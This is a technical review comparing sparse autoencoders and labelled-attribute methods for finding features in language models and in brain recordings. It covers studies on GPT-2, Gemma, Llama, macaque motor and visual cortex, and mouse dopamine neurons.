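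Neither cortical result is statistically significant. With 110 and 58 neurons, correlations would have needed to exceed roughly 0.19 and 0.26, respectively, to reach significance, so the recordings could not reliably detect a weak effect. Even a strong correlation could have another explanation, because a noisy neuron would tend both to look uninterpretable and to match nothing well. For now, the cortical data provide almost no support for the theory.

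### How far trained autoencoders fall short

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested SAEs on a harder artificial problem in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). They placed 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time, and gave each SAE the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. When all features were equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features (one found three of the 3,200). The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the features.

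They then made some features much rarer than others, as in real language models. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered between 7% and 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. The reconstruction scores alone would not have shown this difference.

This is a severe test. It has 32 features per dimension, and even without its constant, the formula $k\log(K/k)$ gives a requirement of about 100 dimensions, which is all that are available. Yet random directions satisfy the spark condition, and TopK's success with equally common features shows that an SAE can find them. The data therefore contained a solution, and the other designs failed because of how they searched for it.

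The true features of a language model are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with versions whose training they deliberately restricted. In one version, the reconstruction directions stayed at their random starting values. In another, each direction could move at most about 37 degrees from its start (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8). In a third, the readout weights stayed random. The main tests used SAEs with 73,728 latents on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B.

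SAEs with constrained directions scored close to fully trained ones:

- They explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85%.
- Descriptions of their latents predicted which texts would activate them with an accuracy of 0.87, compared with 0.90.
- A single latent detected a named concept, such as a profession or a sentiment, with an accuracy of 0.69, compared with 0.72.
- On a test of editing one fact about a subject while leaving others alone, such as moving Paris to Japan but keeping its people French-speaking, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72.

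These scores show that passing the usual tests does not prove that an SAE has found a model's features, but they are weaker evidence that training accomplishes nothing. A direction that keeps a cosine of at least 0.8 with its start can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that start. A random start is almost perpendicular to any given feature direction, so an SAE can still learn a lot under this constraint. With completely fixed reconstruction directions, the explained variance fell to 58% and the editing score to between 0.57 and 0.62. Only the single-latent score barely changed, probably because some of the 73,728 latents will match almost any concept by chance.

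SAEs trained on the same data also learn different features, a finding by Paulo and Belrose that Korznikov and colleagues cite. Changing the number of latents changes the features too. Dorrell gives the example of base64, a way of writing binary data as text. A small SAE learned one latent for it, and larger ones split it into separate latents for letters, digits and encoded plain text.

Dorrell traces much of this to the dictionary objective. In an optimal dictionary, two features are stable if each can still take its extreme values while the other is off. If two features have similar directions and are never off together, the dictionary can lower its loss by merging parts of them. Whittington and colleagues' argument depends on a similar property of the data, since their worst case assumes that every feature can reach its extreme whatever the others do. Sparsity and energy penalties therefore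 both favour features that vary freely with respect to one another, and the inputs determine whether features vary this way. Dorrell found that real SAEs satisfy the conditions for an optimum on their training text and increasingly violate them on text less similar to it. The choice of training text thus affects a sparse dictionary much as the choice of labels affects dPCA.

### Replies from defenders

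Korznikov and colleagues call their results a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict on SAEs. Shi and colleagues add that the handicapped SAEs still trained their thresholds and any weights that were not fixed. Using the five best latents for a concept instead of one widened the gap between the handicapped and fully trained SAEs, with the handicapped ones scoring 3% to 8% lower. In two other model layers, both kinds of SAE scored about 0.5 on fact editing, so that test could not have distinguished them. A stricter editing test by Makelov and colleagues did distinguish fixed random directions from trained ones.

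Better evidence for dictionaries comes from comparing networks. In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025), Longon, Klindt and Khosla trained pairs of toy networks on the same 64 sparse features from different random starts. The networks in each pair combined their shared features differently, so hardly any unit had a close counterpart in the other network. Such differences make some mismatch unavoidable. If units in one network each carry a single feature and units in another each mix three equally, even the best match has a correlation of only 0.58.

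Longon and colleagues then trained a TopK SAE on each network and matched latents instead of units. This greatly improved the match for networks with 16 or 32 units but worsened it for those with 8, possibly because the two 8-unit networks had few features in common. Latents also matched better than units in vision networks trained on photographs. An arbitrary choice of axes would be unlikely to make two independently trained networks look more alike, so the SAEs must have recovered some structure that the networks share.

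This is consistent with the disagreement between dictionaries, because two SAEs can share many latents and differ on the rest. The artificial tests suggest that they would share the features that occur often. A defender could also argue that each dictionary is a different sample from a much larger stock of real features, in which case wider dictionaries should agree more. But Dorrell's analysis predicts that very wide dictionaries keep splitting features, so only agreement at intermediate widths would support this argument.

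### What each method entitles one to call a feature

Shi and colleagues distinguish six claims that people make about a feature:

1. Some readout predicts its value better than a guess made without the activity.
2. A stated type of readout recovers its value accurately.
3. A method recovers its direction from the activity, apart from order, sign and scale.
4. Replacing the activity with a reconstruction preserves the network's behaviour.
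5. Changing the feature changes behaviour through the proposed pathway.
6. The account predicts the results of interventions that the researchers did not use to build it.

Successful demixing supports the second claim. If dPCA finds a clean decision component, the decision can be recovered from a weighted sum of the neurons' activity. This holds even if someone else prefers different labels, but the result gives no reason to think that "decision" is one of the network's own parts.

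A sparse dictionary is meant to establish the third claim, but it succeeds only if the features are sparse enough and the training procedure finds them. Researchers can establish the fourth or fifth claim without the third. The handicapped SAEs edited facts about as well as trained ones, so a successful edit does not show that a latent points along one of the model's own directions. Without further evidence, a latent is best described as a direction that helps summarise this layer's activity compactly, for this training text and this number of latents.

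If a unit responds to only one of the variables tested, its axis is part of the network and does not depend on the method of analysis, so the rotation problem does not arise. The unit may still be mislabeled, because it may also respond to a variable that nobody has tested.

Agreement between methods would be stronger evidence than success on any one of these tests, because methods based on labels and methods based on sparsity make different assumptions. If a direction fitted from labels closely matches a latent from an SAE trained without labels, chance is a poor explanation for the match. Even the closest of 73,728 random directions in 2,304 dimensions would typically have a cosine of only about 0.1 with a given direction.

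## Labelled attribute directions against learned dictionaries in language models

Researchers can fit labelled directions and a sparse dictionary to the same language model activations, then test both by using them to change the model's behaviour. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) does this with GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with about 117 million parameters. The model has to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", where the right answer is "Mary".

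The three attributes of the sentence that matter are the recipient's name (Mary), the giver's name (John, the grammatical subject), and which of the two comes first. Wang and colleagues had earlier traced the task to 26 attention heads. Some heads detect the repeated name and pass on its identity and position. Others, called name movers, use this signal to copy the other name to the output.

### Averages as a dictionary

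For each head, Makelov and colleagues built an atom for every value $v$ of every attribute $A$:

$$u_{A=v} = \text{mean}(x \mid A=v) - \text{mean}(x)$$

The activity for the example sentence is then approximately the overall mean plus three atoms: one for Mary as recipient, one for John as giver and one for the recipient coming first.

These are the same main-effect averages that dPCA starts from. Here, averaging over givers and word orders isolates the recipient. Unlike dPCA, the labelled dictionary keeps one atom per value and takes the values from the labels, so it needs no readout. It also omits interaction terms, which seems to have done little harm, because giving each name separate atoms for first and second position produced nearly the same reconstructions.

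Both methods need attributes that vary independently. Suppose the recipient comes first in half of all sentences, but in 80% of those where Mary is the recipient. If order is coded as 1 when the recipient comes first and −1 otherwise, it averages 0 overall and 0.6 in Mary's sentences. Mary's atom would then include 0.6 times the order direction, and swapping it for Anna's would partly change the order too. dPCA avoids this by weighting every condition equally, which requires data for every combination of attribute values. Makelov and colleagues avoided it by generating sentences in which the attributes were independent, so they could compute the atoms from 20,000 sentences even though about 93,000 combinations exist. For correlated attributes, they recommend fitting all the atoms jointly by least squares.

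### More names than dimensions

The sentences used 216 names, any of which could be the recipient or the giver, so the dictionary has 216 + 216 + 2 = 434 atoms. The queries, keys and outputs of a GPT-2 attention head have 64 dimensions each, so this labelled dictionary is overcomplete, with 6.8 atoms per dimension. This is almost the same ratio as in the Gemma autoencoders. Exactly three atoms are active on each sentence.

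The atoms for the six vibration frequencies needed only five dimensions, but the same arrangement for 216 names would need 215, more than an attention head has. A task variable with enough values can therefore produce the crowding that the dictionary model describes.

Superposition also requires the atoms to distinguish the names, which the count alone does not show, because one can compute 434 averages from any 64-dimensional activity, even if many of them coincide. Successful edits are some evidence that the atoms do this, but Makelov and colleagues edited several heads at once, so the edits don't show that a single head distinguishes all 216 names. SAEs trained on the queries of one name mover are more direct evidence, since they often contained a latent for nearly every recipient. However, the matching criterion was loose, because a latent could count as a match even if only about a third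 of the sentences that activated it had the right name.

### Swapping one atom or dozens of latents

To change the recipient from Mary to Anna, one subtracts Mary's atom and adds Anna's. Makelov and colleagues compared this edit with a true intervention, in which they inserted the activations from the same sentence with Anna in place of Mary. The two led to the same prediction more than 80% of the time for edits to the recipient and the word order. Edits to the giver's name were mostly uninformative, because changing who gives the book rarely changes who receives it, so the model's prediction already matched that of the true intervention before any edit.

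The researchers also trained two kinds of SAE, one on sentences from the task and the other on general web text. For each sentence, a search algorithm chose which latents to remove or add to bring the activity as close as possible to that of the true intervention. This gave the SAEs an advantage, because the labelled edit used no information about the target activity beyond the new name or order.

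The task SAEs still did worse. With up to six changes, they could edit the word order but could change the recipient only slightly. The web-text SAEs often needed 32 or more changes for a noticeable effect, and some edits failed even then. These larger edits often replaced almost all of the reconstruction, which is easy to do with any dictionary.

As a baseline, Makelov and colleagues trained task SAEs whose reconstruction directions stayed at their random starting values. Ordinary task SAEs did much better, so training on the task had found useful directions. The web-text SAEs did about as well as the baseline.

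This resembles a test proposed earlier for the reconciling view, which predicts that a few atoms from a dictionary fitted to rich data add up to each task-variable direction. At face value, the result favours the view that the models are rivals, though a better dictionary might have passed the test. The web-text SAEs were weak even by their own measures. Between 20% and 90% of their latents were dead, and the researchers had not tuned them exhaustively. The random-direction SAEs also had the advantage of training on the task.

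The labelled dictionary's success is more informative about the network, because its atoms also explain part of the computation. A head's attention to a word depends on the dot product of a query and a key, which splits into dot products between their atoms. In one name mover, most of these were close to zero. The exceptions paired an attribute with itself: giver with giver, recipient with recipient, and order with order. The recipient pairing was negative, which suggests that this head suppresses attention to both names and uses their order to tell them apart. Two other name movers did not suppress attention to the recipient.

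### Feature occlusion and over-splitting

The queries of that head contain both names, and removing either changes the model's preference for the right answer by a similar amount. Yet Makelov and colleagues never found SAE latents for more than 22 of the 216 givers, even after trying up to 8,192 latents, 100,000 training sentences and a wide range of sparsity penalties. They call this feature occlusion, where a slightly larger feature keeps the SAE from learning a smaller one.

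The recipients' atoms were only slightly longer than the givers'. When the researchers subtracted a growing fraction of each recipient's atom from the activity, the SAEs found more givers and fewer recipients. Simulations with random directions of the same average lengths reproduced the effect when latents had to match features closely, but it faded under looser criteria.

The sparsity penalty offers a partial explanation. If a feature has length $a$ and the penalty is $\lambda$, a latent devoted to it lowers the SAE's loss on each input where the feature is active by

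$$\left(a-\frac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2$$

provided that $a$ exceeds $\lambda/2$. At $\lambda = 1$, the reduction is 0.25 for a feature of length 1 and 0.09 for one of length 0.8. A 20% difference in length thus becomes nearly a threefold difference in benefit. This can't be the whole explanation, because occlusion persisted when the researchers varied the penalty a hundredfold.

Word order has only two values, but the SAEs often split it into ten or more latents, each active on a small set of sentences with no obvious meaning in common. Makelov and colleagues call this over-splitting. Similar latents appeared with different random starts and different training sentences, so overfitting is not the only cause.

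They reproduced over-splitting with two clouds of points in 100 dimensions, centred 2 units from the origin in opposite directions. A typical point was about 10 units from its cloud's centre, so the centre's position accounted for only about 4% of the point's squared distance from the origin. Extra latents can reduce the loss by describing the spread within each cloud. An SAE with 1,000 randomly drawn directions had a lower loss than the best SAE with one latent per cloud, and more training data would not change this.

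Occlusion and over-splitting are findings about SAEs, because the givers' names affected GPT-2's output even though most had no latent. Makelov and colleagues also point out that splitting a binary attribute is not necessarily a mistake, since the attribute may not belong to the best sparse description of the activity.

### Attributes that cannot vary independently

Real-world attributes rarely occur in every combination. For example, Paris is in France and therefore in Europe, so no true sentence can place it on another continent. In *RAVEL*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) compared methods on such attributes in the larger model Llama 2 7B, covering cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations.

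The most successful methods were versions of distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a subspace from interventions. To find a subspace for "continent", researchers give the model a prompt that asks which continent Paris is in, and replace the activity inside a candidate subspace with the activity from a sentence about Tokyo. Training adjusts the subspace until the model answers "Asia". If the subspace isolates the continent, the same swap should not change the answer to a question about the language spoken in Paris.

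The RAVEL score averages how often the intended attribute changes and how often the others stay the same. Replacing the whole activity vector scored about 40%, because it changes all the attributes at once. SAEs scored 49% on new entities and 47% on new prompts, while DAS scored 57% on both. A version of DAS trained to keep the other attributes unchanged scored 60% and 66%, respectively.

DAS had a built-in advantage because its training objective is nearly the same as the quantity the benchmark measures. With the SAE, the researchers used labels only to choose among its latents after training. The SAE's imperfect reconstruction also changed the activity in ways unrelated to the attribute.

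Mueller and colleagues (2025) made a more even comparison in *MIB*. They used the same procedure to select from single units, principal components and SAE latents, learning from labelled interventions which entries to swap, so all three sets of axes used labels in the same way. The table gives the percentage of interventions with the predicted result in Gemma-2-2B, averaged over layers. The last column is for the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question.

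| Axes | Continent | Country | Language | Answer position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace learned by DAS | 75 | 57 | 62 | 77 |
| Single units | 66 | 53 | 54 | 63 |
| Principal components | 63 | 47 | 50 | 52 |
| SAE latents | 64 | 49 | 53 | 51 |
| Whole activity vector | 48 | 49 | 45 | 44 |

The SAE latents did no better than the model's own units. This counts against SAEs more than their gap to DAS does, because SAEs are trained to find better axes than single units. But the result covers only one published collection of SAEs and a few chosen variables, and a different sparse dictionary could do better.

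### Concepts taken from the dictionary's own labels

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) took the concepts in *AxBench* from published descriptions of SAE latents, so each concept had at least a nominal latent. They used 500 concepts for each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Each concept had 144 training texts, half of which contained it. Their simplest method subtracts the average activity for texts without the concept from the average for texts with it. This is a labelled dictionary for an attribute with two values, since the difference points the same way as the atom for "concept present" and is twice as long.

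The detection score is the chance that a text with the concept gets a higher value than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. In the steering test, the researchers added each direction to the model's activations while it followed an unrelated instruction. A second language model gave each answer separate ratings from 0 to 2 for fluency, relevance to the instruction and presence of the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero.

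| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Difference between averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear classifier | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE latent with the published description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with the training texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

Choosing SAE latents using the training texts, rather than the latents' descriptions, closed 90% of the detection gap between SAEs and the difference-in-means method. The SAEs' low score therefore came mostly from poor descriptions, as Wu and colleagues partly acknowledge. The detection test is also little evidence about the model's activity, because counting how often each word appears in the text worked almost as well as the best methods.

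The linear classifier was excellent at detection but poor at steering. A classifier learns readout weights, while the difference between averages estimates reconstruction weights, which would explain this result. Prompting steered far better than either method.

The SAEs' steering scores also depended on how researchers matched latents to concepts. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag posts by topic. They searched SAEs with 131,000 latents for the latents whose activity best matched a tag, and kept up to 50 latent-tag pairs per forum. In Gemma-2-9B, steering with these latents scored almost as high as the reference score for LoRA, a method that trains small additions to a model's weights. It matched that score on several forums, though prompting was still better. The SAEs came from the same public collection that Wu and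 colleagues had used, so the earlier results had understated what some latents could do.

However, Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best matches, and the LoRA reference came from a different set of concepts. Their results show that many latents have effects that fit their labels, but not that the dictionary contains a good latent for whatever concept a researcher needs.

### When labelled methods fail too

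A variable that no method can isolate is more informative about the network than one that only SAEs fail to isolate. In RAVEL, none of the five supervised methods could separate a city's country from its language, or its latitude from its longitude, but they could separate language from continent. Country and language are closely related, so their entanglement is unsurprising. Latitude and longitude are much less correlated, so correlation alone is a poor explanation for both cases.

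Huang and colleagues treat such failures as evidence about how the model organises its knowledge. The model could store the two attributes in a shared subspace, or it could store them separately and compute the language from the country in later layers. In the second case, changing the country should also change the language. The swaps alone do not distinguish these explanations.

How separate the attributes are also depends on the layer. When the researchers changed a city's country, its other attributes stayed the same about half the time in layer 8 of Llama 2 and 80% of the time in layer 16.

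Mueller and colleagues report a different failure on two-digit addition, where they looked for a variable that records whether to carry the one. In Gemma-2-2B, every method performed at about chance, and in Llama 3.1 8B, DAS averaged 54%. The models may not use such a variable, or they may store it in a form that no linear subspace can isolate.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that one team improved on the benchmark's results for locating variables by using low-dimensional and nonlinear projections. This hints that linear subspaces leave something out. But a flexible nonlinear map could itself compute the variable from other information in the activity, so its success is weaker evidence that the network had already computed it.

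Results from GPT-2 also show that the choice of labels can matter. Makelov and colleagues described the same sentences by their first, second and third names, instead of by recipient, giver and order. Both sets of labels contain the same information, but the dictionary based on name positions approximated the model's behaviour poorly. The name positions interact, because Mary is the recipient only if the third name is someone else's. The network's activity is thus closer to a simple sum when the labels are recipient, giver and order than when they are name positions. This is evidence about the network's representation, though it does not single out one correct description.

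### Features that nobody had named

The SAEs for the name task also learned features outside the chosen labels. One latent responded to a group of 23 recipients, and another responded to recipients whose names began with "E". On ordinary web text, the second latent was active just before other words beginning with "E", so its label in the name task described only part of what it tracked. One attention head also had many latents for the gender associated with a name, though adding gender to the labelled dictionary did not improve its scores.

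Latents like these can together describe names accurately even though none of them matches a single name. Suppose every name belongs to two overlapping pairs and each pair has a latent. Two active latents then identify the name, but each is also active for another name. A test for one latent per name would score this dictionary poorly. Makelov and colleagues think their SAEs learned something like it, with larger groups. To allow for this, they let the search use any latents in its edits, so such grouping does not explain why the SAEs edited names so badly.

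Dictionary features led researchers to the character-count curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is a better example of discovery. Benchmarks don't measure such discoveries, because each begins with a list of named attributes or concepts. Even the successful steering results cover few latents. With 11 forums and at most 50 pairs from each, Jørgensen and Hansen tested fewer than 0.5% of the latents in each SAE. Their results don't show whether the others are features of the model or by-products of the fit.

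## Sparse decompositions of brain recordings

Neuroscientists can also search recordings for components that are active only some of the time, without using task labels. They have much less data than researchers who study language models. A recording usually covers tens to thousands of neurons during a few kinds of behaviour, and researchers can't quickly record a brain's responses to millions of new inputs. Most of these decompositions therefore have far fewer components than neurons.

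### Factors that are sparse in time

*Recovering the building blocks of separable computations from neural population activity*, by Zimnik, An and colleagues, introduces sparse component analysis (SCA). SCA is based on the idea that a brain area performs several computations that do not always run at the same time. For example, a monkey can prepare a reach for a long or a short time before making it. If each computation has its own factors (signals shared by many neurons), those factors are inactive more often than mixtures of them would be.

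Let $X$ contain the activity, with one row per moment and one column per neuron. Leaving out constant offsets, SCA minimises

$$\lVert G(X - XUV)\rVert^2 + \lambda_s \lVert XU \rVert_1 + \lambda_o \lVert VV^\top - I \rVert^2$$

$U$ contains the readout weights, $XU$ gives the factors' values over time, and $V$ contains the reconstruction weights, with one unit-length row per factor. $G$ gives extra weight to moments with low overall firing, because vigorous movements would otherwise dominate the fit. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises the sum of the factors' absolute values. These two terms resemble the loss of an early SAE, but SCA has no ReLU, so its factors can be negative.

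The third term penalises overlap between the factors' directions. It is zero only if all the directions are orthogonal, which requires at least as many neurons as factors. With $K$ factors and $N < K$ neurons, it is at least $K(K-N)/N$. SCA therefore penalises an overcomplete dictionary even when one would be the right description.

A sparsity penalty selects the wrong axes for parts that are always active together, as in the earlier example of a stimulus and a decision. For two factors, we can calculate how much overlap causes this error. Suppose each is active for one second with value 1, and they overlap for a share $\tau$ of that second. Their absolute values add up to 2. After a 45-degree rotation, every moment when one or both factors are active contributes $\sqrt{2}$, so the total is $\sqrt{2}(2-\tau)$. The rotated version has the lower penalty once $\tau$ exceeds $2 - \sqrt{2}$, or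 about 0.586. Zimnik and colleagues consider this limitation acceptable, since it is unclear whether two signals that nearly always occur together are separate processes.

### Reaching, cycling and mating

In the first test, monkeys saw one of eight targets, waited for a cue, reached, held the new position and then returned when they chose. SCA received the motor cortex activity without any information about these stages. Some of its eight factors were active mainly while the monkey prepared, some while it moved and some while it held a position. For every factor, a single stage accounted for more than 60% of the variance between reach directions. SCA separated the stages more cleanly than a PCA with the same weighting, while capturing nearly the same amount of variance.

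The researchers compared these factors with subspaces they had fitted using the known timing of the three stages. Combining directions from just one stage's subspace reproduced an SCA factor with an average $R^2$ of 0.93. The average was 0.79 for PCA factors and 0.72 for randomly rotated PCA factors. dPCA, with reach direction as its label, found factors that depended strongly on direction but mixed the three stages.

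The posture factors are the best argument for leaving out the labels. Neuroscientists had long distinguished preparation from movement but had only recently recognised a separate signal for posture. Subspaces fitted using only preparation and movement mixed the posture and movement signals. SCA separated them without researchers having to specify posture in advance.

Because SCA rewards sparsity, it might produce sparse factors even when the data have no sparse structure. To check this, Zimnik and colleagues applied SCA to the delay period alone, where they expected no further stages, and its factors were no more concentrated in time than those of PCA (p = 0.68). However, when they removed the third term, which favors directions at right angles, and requested too many factors, SCA split outward and return reaches into largely separate factors, although the two kinds of reach share many dimensions.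 This resembles the over-splitting that Makelov and colleagues saw in SAEs. The third term prevents this splitting, but it would also hide real features whose directions are similar.

In a second task, monkeys turned a hand pedal for half a cycle to seven cycles. SCA again found factors for preparation, movement and posture, plus some that became active about half a second before the monkey stopped. The same factors were active in the same order during four-cycle and seven-cycle movements, but the seven-cycle movements had a longer stretch of steady cycling in the middle.

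In the task with a pedal for each hand, the researchers fitted 50 factors to the activity of 586 neurons. Most neurons were active both when the left arm moved alone and when the right arm did, but almost no factors were. When both arms moved, the left-arm and right-arm factors were active together, though usually less strongly than when one arm moved alone. A few factors were active only during two-handed cycling, so the activity for both arms was not the sum of the activity for each. An analysis with only the labels "left arm" and "right arm" could have missed these factors.

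The other two tests used very different networks:

- In eight mating male *C. elegans* worms, the researchers recorded 49 to 54 neurons each. Factors correlated with their best-matching behaviour, such as turning or copulation, at 0.47 on average, compared with 0.37 for PCA. Worm neurons are fairly specialised, and many factors relied on only a few of them.
- In an artificial network trained on 15 tasks, the units mixed many computations. SCA found factors for the relevant stimulus, the decision and the moment to respond, and several tasks shared them.

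Some of the factors may exist only because SCA is linear. Zimnik and colleagues built a version in which a small neural network turns the factors into firing rates. On the one-handed cycling data, this version needed 10 factors to explain more than 70% of the held-out variance, whereas linear SCA needed 40. Many neurons' firing rates followed distorted versions of a smooth wave, and a linear method needs extra factors to describe the distortion. The main groups of factors were similar in both versions, so the groups are better supported than the number of factors.

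### Between the two models

SCA uses a sparsity penalty and no labels, like the dictionary model, but it finds a small number of nearly perpendicular directions, like the subspace model. Its factors are much less sparse than SAE latents. During an outward reach, two to four of the eight factors were prominent at each stage, compared with about 100 of 16,000 latents in a Gemma SAE. Zimnik and colleagues describe their factors only as sparser than mixtures would be.

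They expect sparser factors in richer tasks, where different conditions would engage different computations. The reconciling view makes a similar prediction, and the roughly 25 components in the Pac-Man experiment are consistent with it. SCA can test whether factors become sparser as tasks become richer, but it can't test the other half of that view, that factors outnumber neurons, because its third term discourages such solutions.

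### Separating signals by their time course

Some neurons carry several signals that differ mainly in timing. Midbrain dopamine neurons seem to respond to a reward in two overlapping waves, an early one that reflects how noticeable the event is (its salience) and a later one that reflects how good it is (its value). Researchers can separate the two signals using a neuron's firing rate over time, but not its rate at one moment, because that is a single number.

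Suppose each unit of salience adds 4 spikes in a first time window and 1 in a second, while each unit of value adds 1 and 3. A neuron that fires 6 extra spikes in the first window and 7 in the second must have responded to one unit of salience and two of value. The total of 13 spikes alone would also fit other combinations.

Tolooshams, Matias and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable deep learning for deconvolutional analysis of neural signals*, built a convolutional sparse autoencoder at Harvard that uses this principle. For one neuron on one trial, it models the activity as

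$$a + \sum_k \sum_e s_{ke}\, h_k(t - t_e)$$

where $a$ is the baseline, $t_e$ is the time of event $e$, $h_k$ is a short time course called a kernel, and $s_{ke}$ is the strength of that kernel's response to the event. A further function adapts this sum to spike counts or calcium signals. Training learns the shapes of the kernels and estimates the strengths. It can also estimate the event times, or researchers can supply them.

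The atoms here are time courses, whereas those of an ordinary SAE are patterns across units. Because each kernel can start at any moment, three kernels give about three atoms per time step, which makes the dictionary overcomplete for the time course of a single neuron. But the kernel strengths are separate for every neuron on every trial, so the method does not estimate fixed feature directions across the population and therefore provides little evidence about superposition.

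For the main example, the researchers analysed 40 dopamine neurons in mice that received rewards of 0.1 to 20 microlitres, either unexpectedly or 1.5 seconds after an odour. They fitted one kernel for the odour and two for the reward, all shared across neurons. They gave the method the times of the odour and reward but not the size of the reward. One reward kernel's strength barely changed with reward size and the other's rose steeply, as expected for salience and value respectively.

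The value kernel's strength also tracked reward size better than the neuron's average firing over the 600 ms after the reward. The advantage was clear for unexpected rewards (p = 0.00006) and borderline for expected ones (p = 0.050). Results were similar with less than 8% of the data.

The separation was less clean in calcium recordings of 56 dopamine neurons, for which the researchers used four kernels. Calcium signals rise and fall slowly, so the response to the odour had often not faded when the reward arrived. The kernel strengths beat a simple average only after the researchers summed them across all the reward kernels.

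Other neuroscientists had already proposed the two waves, and the researchers chose two reward kernels to look for them. The result is good evidence for that proposal, but it does not reveal an unsuspected variable. *Perception and neural representation of intermittent odor stimuli in mice* restricts the method further, using known odour times and a single kernel per neuron, so it can measure responses only to events that were already known.

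In *Sparse autoencoders for mechanistic insights on neural computation in naturalistic experiments*, Costa, Matias and colleagues (2025) recorded dopamine axons while a mouse freely explored objects in a box, and compared models with different numbers of kernels. The most stable fit used one kernel in the ventral striatum and two in the dorsal striatum. This agrees with their hypothesis that dorsal axons carry signals besides value, though the number of kernels does not identify the second signal. Ba (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, notes that people usually have to label the components in both brain recordings and language models, and asks whether the components found are the true ones.

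### Wide dictionaries for neural data

A direct counterpart to a language model's SAE would have more latents than recorded neurons. NLDisco, a software package by Pouget, Bhagat and Molas-Medina, applies sparse dictionary learning, a method used in AI interpretability, to many kinds of neural recording. *A pipeline for interpretable neural latent discovery* reports that NLDisco recovered the true features of a synthetic dataset. This test shows that the software works when sparse features exist, but not that a brain has them. Data on the Brain and Mind's tutorial, *NLDisco*, describes the goal as finding latents that correspond to particular behavioural or environmental variables. A latent that matched no measured variable would be more interesting, but much harder to distinguish from noise.

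Sparse decompositions of responses to rich stimuli do find recognisable categories without labels. *Sparse Components Distinguish Visual Pathways & Their Alignment to Neural Networks* reports that one processing stream in the human visual cortex has components for faces, places, bodies, text and food, and another has components for social interactions, implied motion and hand actions. Some components in a third stream were harder to interpret. The clearest components again match categories that neuroscientists already knew.

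*Beyond Black Boxes* (Freeman, Shamash and colleagues, 2025) fitted an overcomplete dictionary to a model of brain recordings rather than to the recordings themselves. The model, POYO+, is a transformer trained on calcium imaging from the visual cortex of 256 mice to predict what a mouse saw and did. The researchers trained a TopK SAE with 192 latents on a 64-dimensional layer of the model. The best version kept 20 latents active at a time, about 10% of the total, and explained 88.5% of the layer's variance.

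The test stimuli were moving gratings with eight directions and five temporal frequencies. POYO+ identified each of these properties correctly about 45% of the time, and its accuracy stayed above 40% when the SAE's reconstruction replaced the original activity. A typical latent was active for 16 of the 40 combinations of direction and frequency, compared with 36 for a typical coordinate of the original layer. The latents were more selective, but a typical one was still far from representing a single feature.

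The match to direction and frequency is also partly expected. The SAE took its input from the layer just before the output, after the model had been asked to decode gratings, so the activity there should largely reflect those two properties. The researchers also matched latents to the grating the model predicted, which often differed from the one the mouse saw.

Some latents did match the genetic type of the recorded neurons, which POYO+ had never learned to predict. Genetic type is not a task variable, but it describes which cells the experimenters recorded rather than anything the mouse perceived. It could also already be read from the layer without the SAE. Deleting the latents for a variable impaired the model's predictions of that variable, which is causal evidence about POYO+. A dictionary for a decoder can show how the decoder uses neural data, but the visual cortex may organise the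 same information differently.

### Why sparse neurons are not sparse features

The best-known evidence for sparsity in the brain concerns neurons. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes*, showed 2,250 natural images to two awake macaques while imaging 1,225 and 982 neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1). On average, each image drove only about 0.5% of these neurons (6.0 and 4.1, respectively) above half their own peak response.

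Each neuron likewise responded strongly to about 0.5% of the images. This average has to match the average percentage of neurons that responded strongly to each image, because both count the same pairs of neurons and images, although Tang and colleagues present the match as an agreement between two kinds of sparseness. The percentage also depends on the stimulus set. A neuron's peak is its largest response to any of the images, so showing more images can raise the peak but not lower it, and a higher peak leaves fewer of the other responses above half of it.

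The weaker responses also matter. Tang and colleagues trained a decoder to identify which of the 2,250 images the monkey had seen, then set some of the responses to zero.

| Responses that the decoder received | Monkey A | Monkey B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 54% correct | 38% correct |
| Only the strongest 0.5% | 28% | 21% |
| All except the strongest 0.5% | About half of full accuracy | About half of full accuracy |
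| All except the strongest 5% | Almost none | Almost none |

The strongest 0.5% of responses thus carry a lot of information, but reaching 99% of full accuracy took the strongest 40% in one monkey and 30% in the other. A downstream area that used only a handful of neurons would lose much of the information available in V1.

In the shared equation, neurons are sparse when few entries of $x$ are large, and features are sparse when few of the values $z_i$ are nonzero. Either can occur without the other. If each feature direction spreads over all the neurons, one active feature changes nearly every neuron's firing rate, so the features are sparse and the neurons are not. If instead 1,000 neurons respond to overlapping 1.8-degree ranges of a moving bar's direction, only about five (0.5%) fire at a time, but the direction is a single variable with a value on every input, so the feature is not sparse.

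If each 1.8-degree range counted as its own feature, the features would be sparse, but each would already have its own neuron, so a dictionary would have nothing to separate. Many V1 neurons in the study preferred specific patterns, such as a particular curve. Zhou and Klindt have a theory of when sparse features should align with single neurons, but they found no significant support for it when they tested it on macaque recordings from a later visual area.

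The word "overcomplete" causes a similar confusion. Tang and colleagues cite theoretical work in which V1 can fire so sparsely because it has at least 200 times as many neurons as supply its thalamic input. Such a code is overcomplete relative to that input. In the dictionary model, features instead outnumber the dimensions of the neurons' own activity. Sparse firing is not evidence for this, because it could also occur if every feature had its own neuron, in which case V1 would have no superposition.

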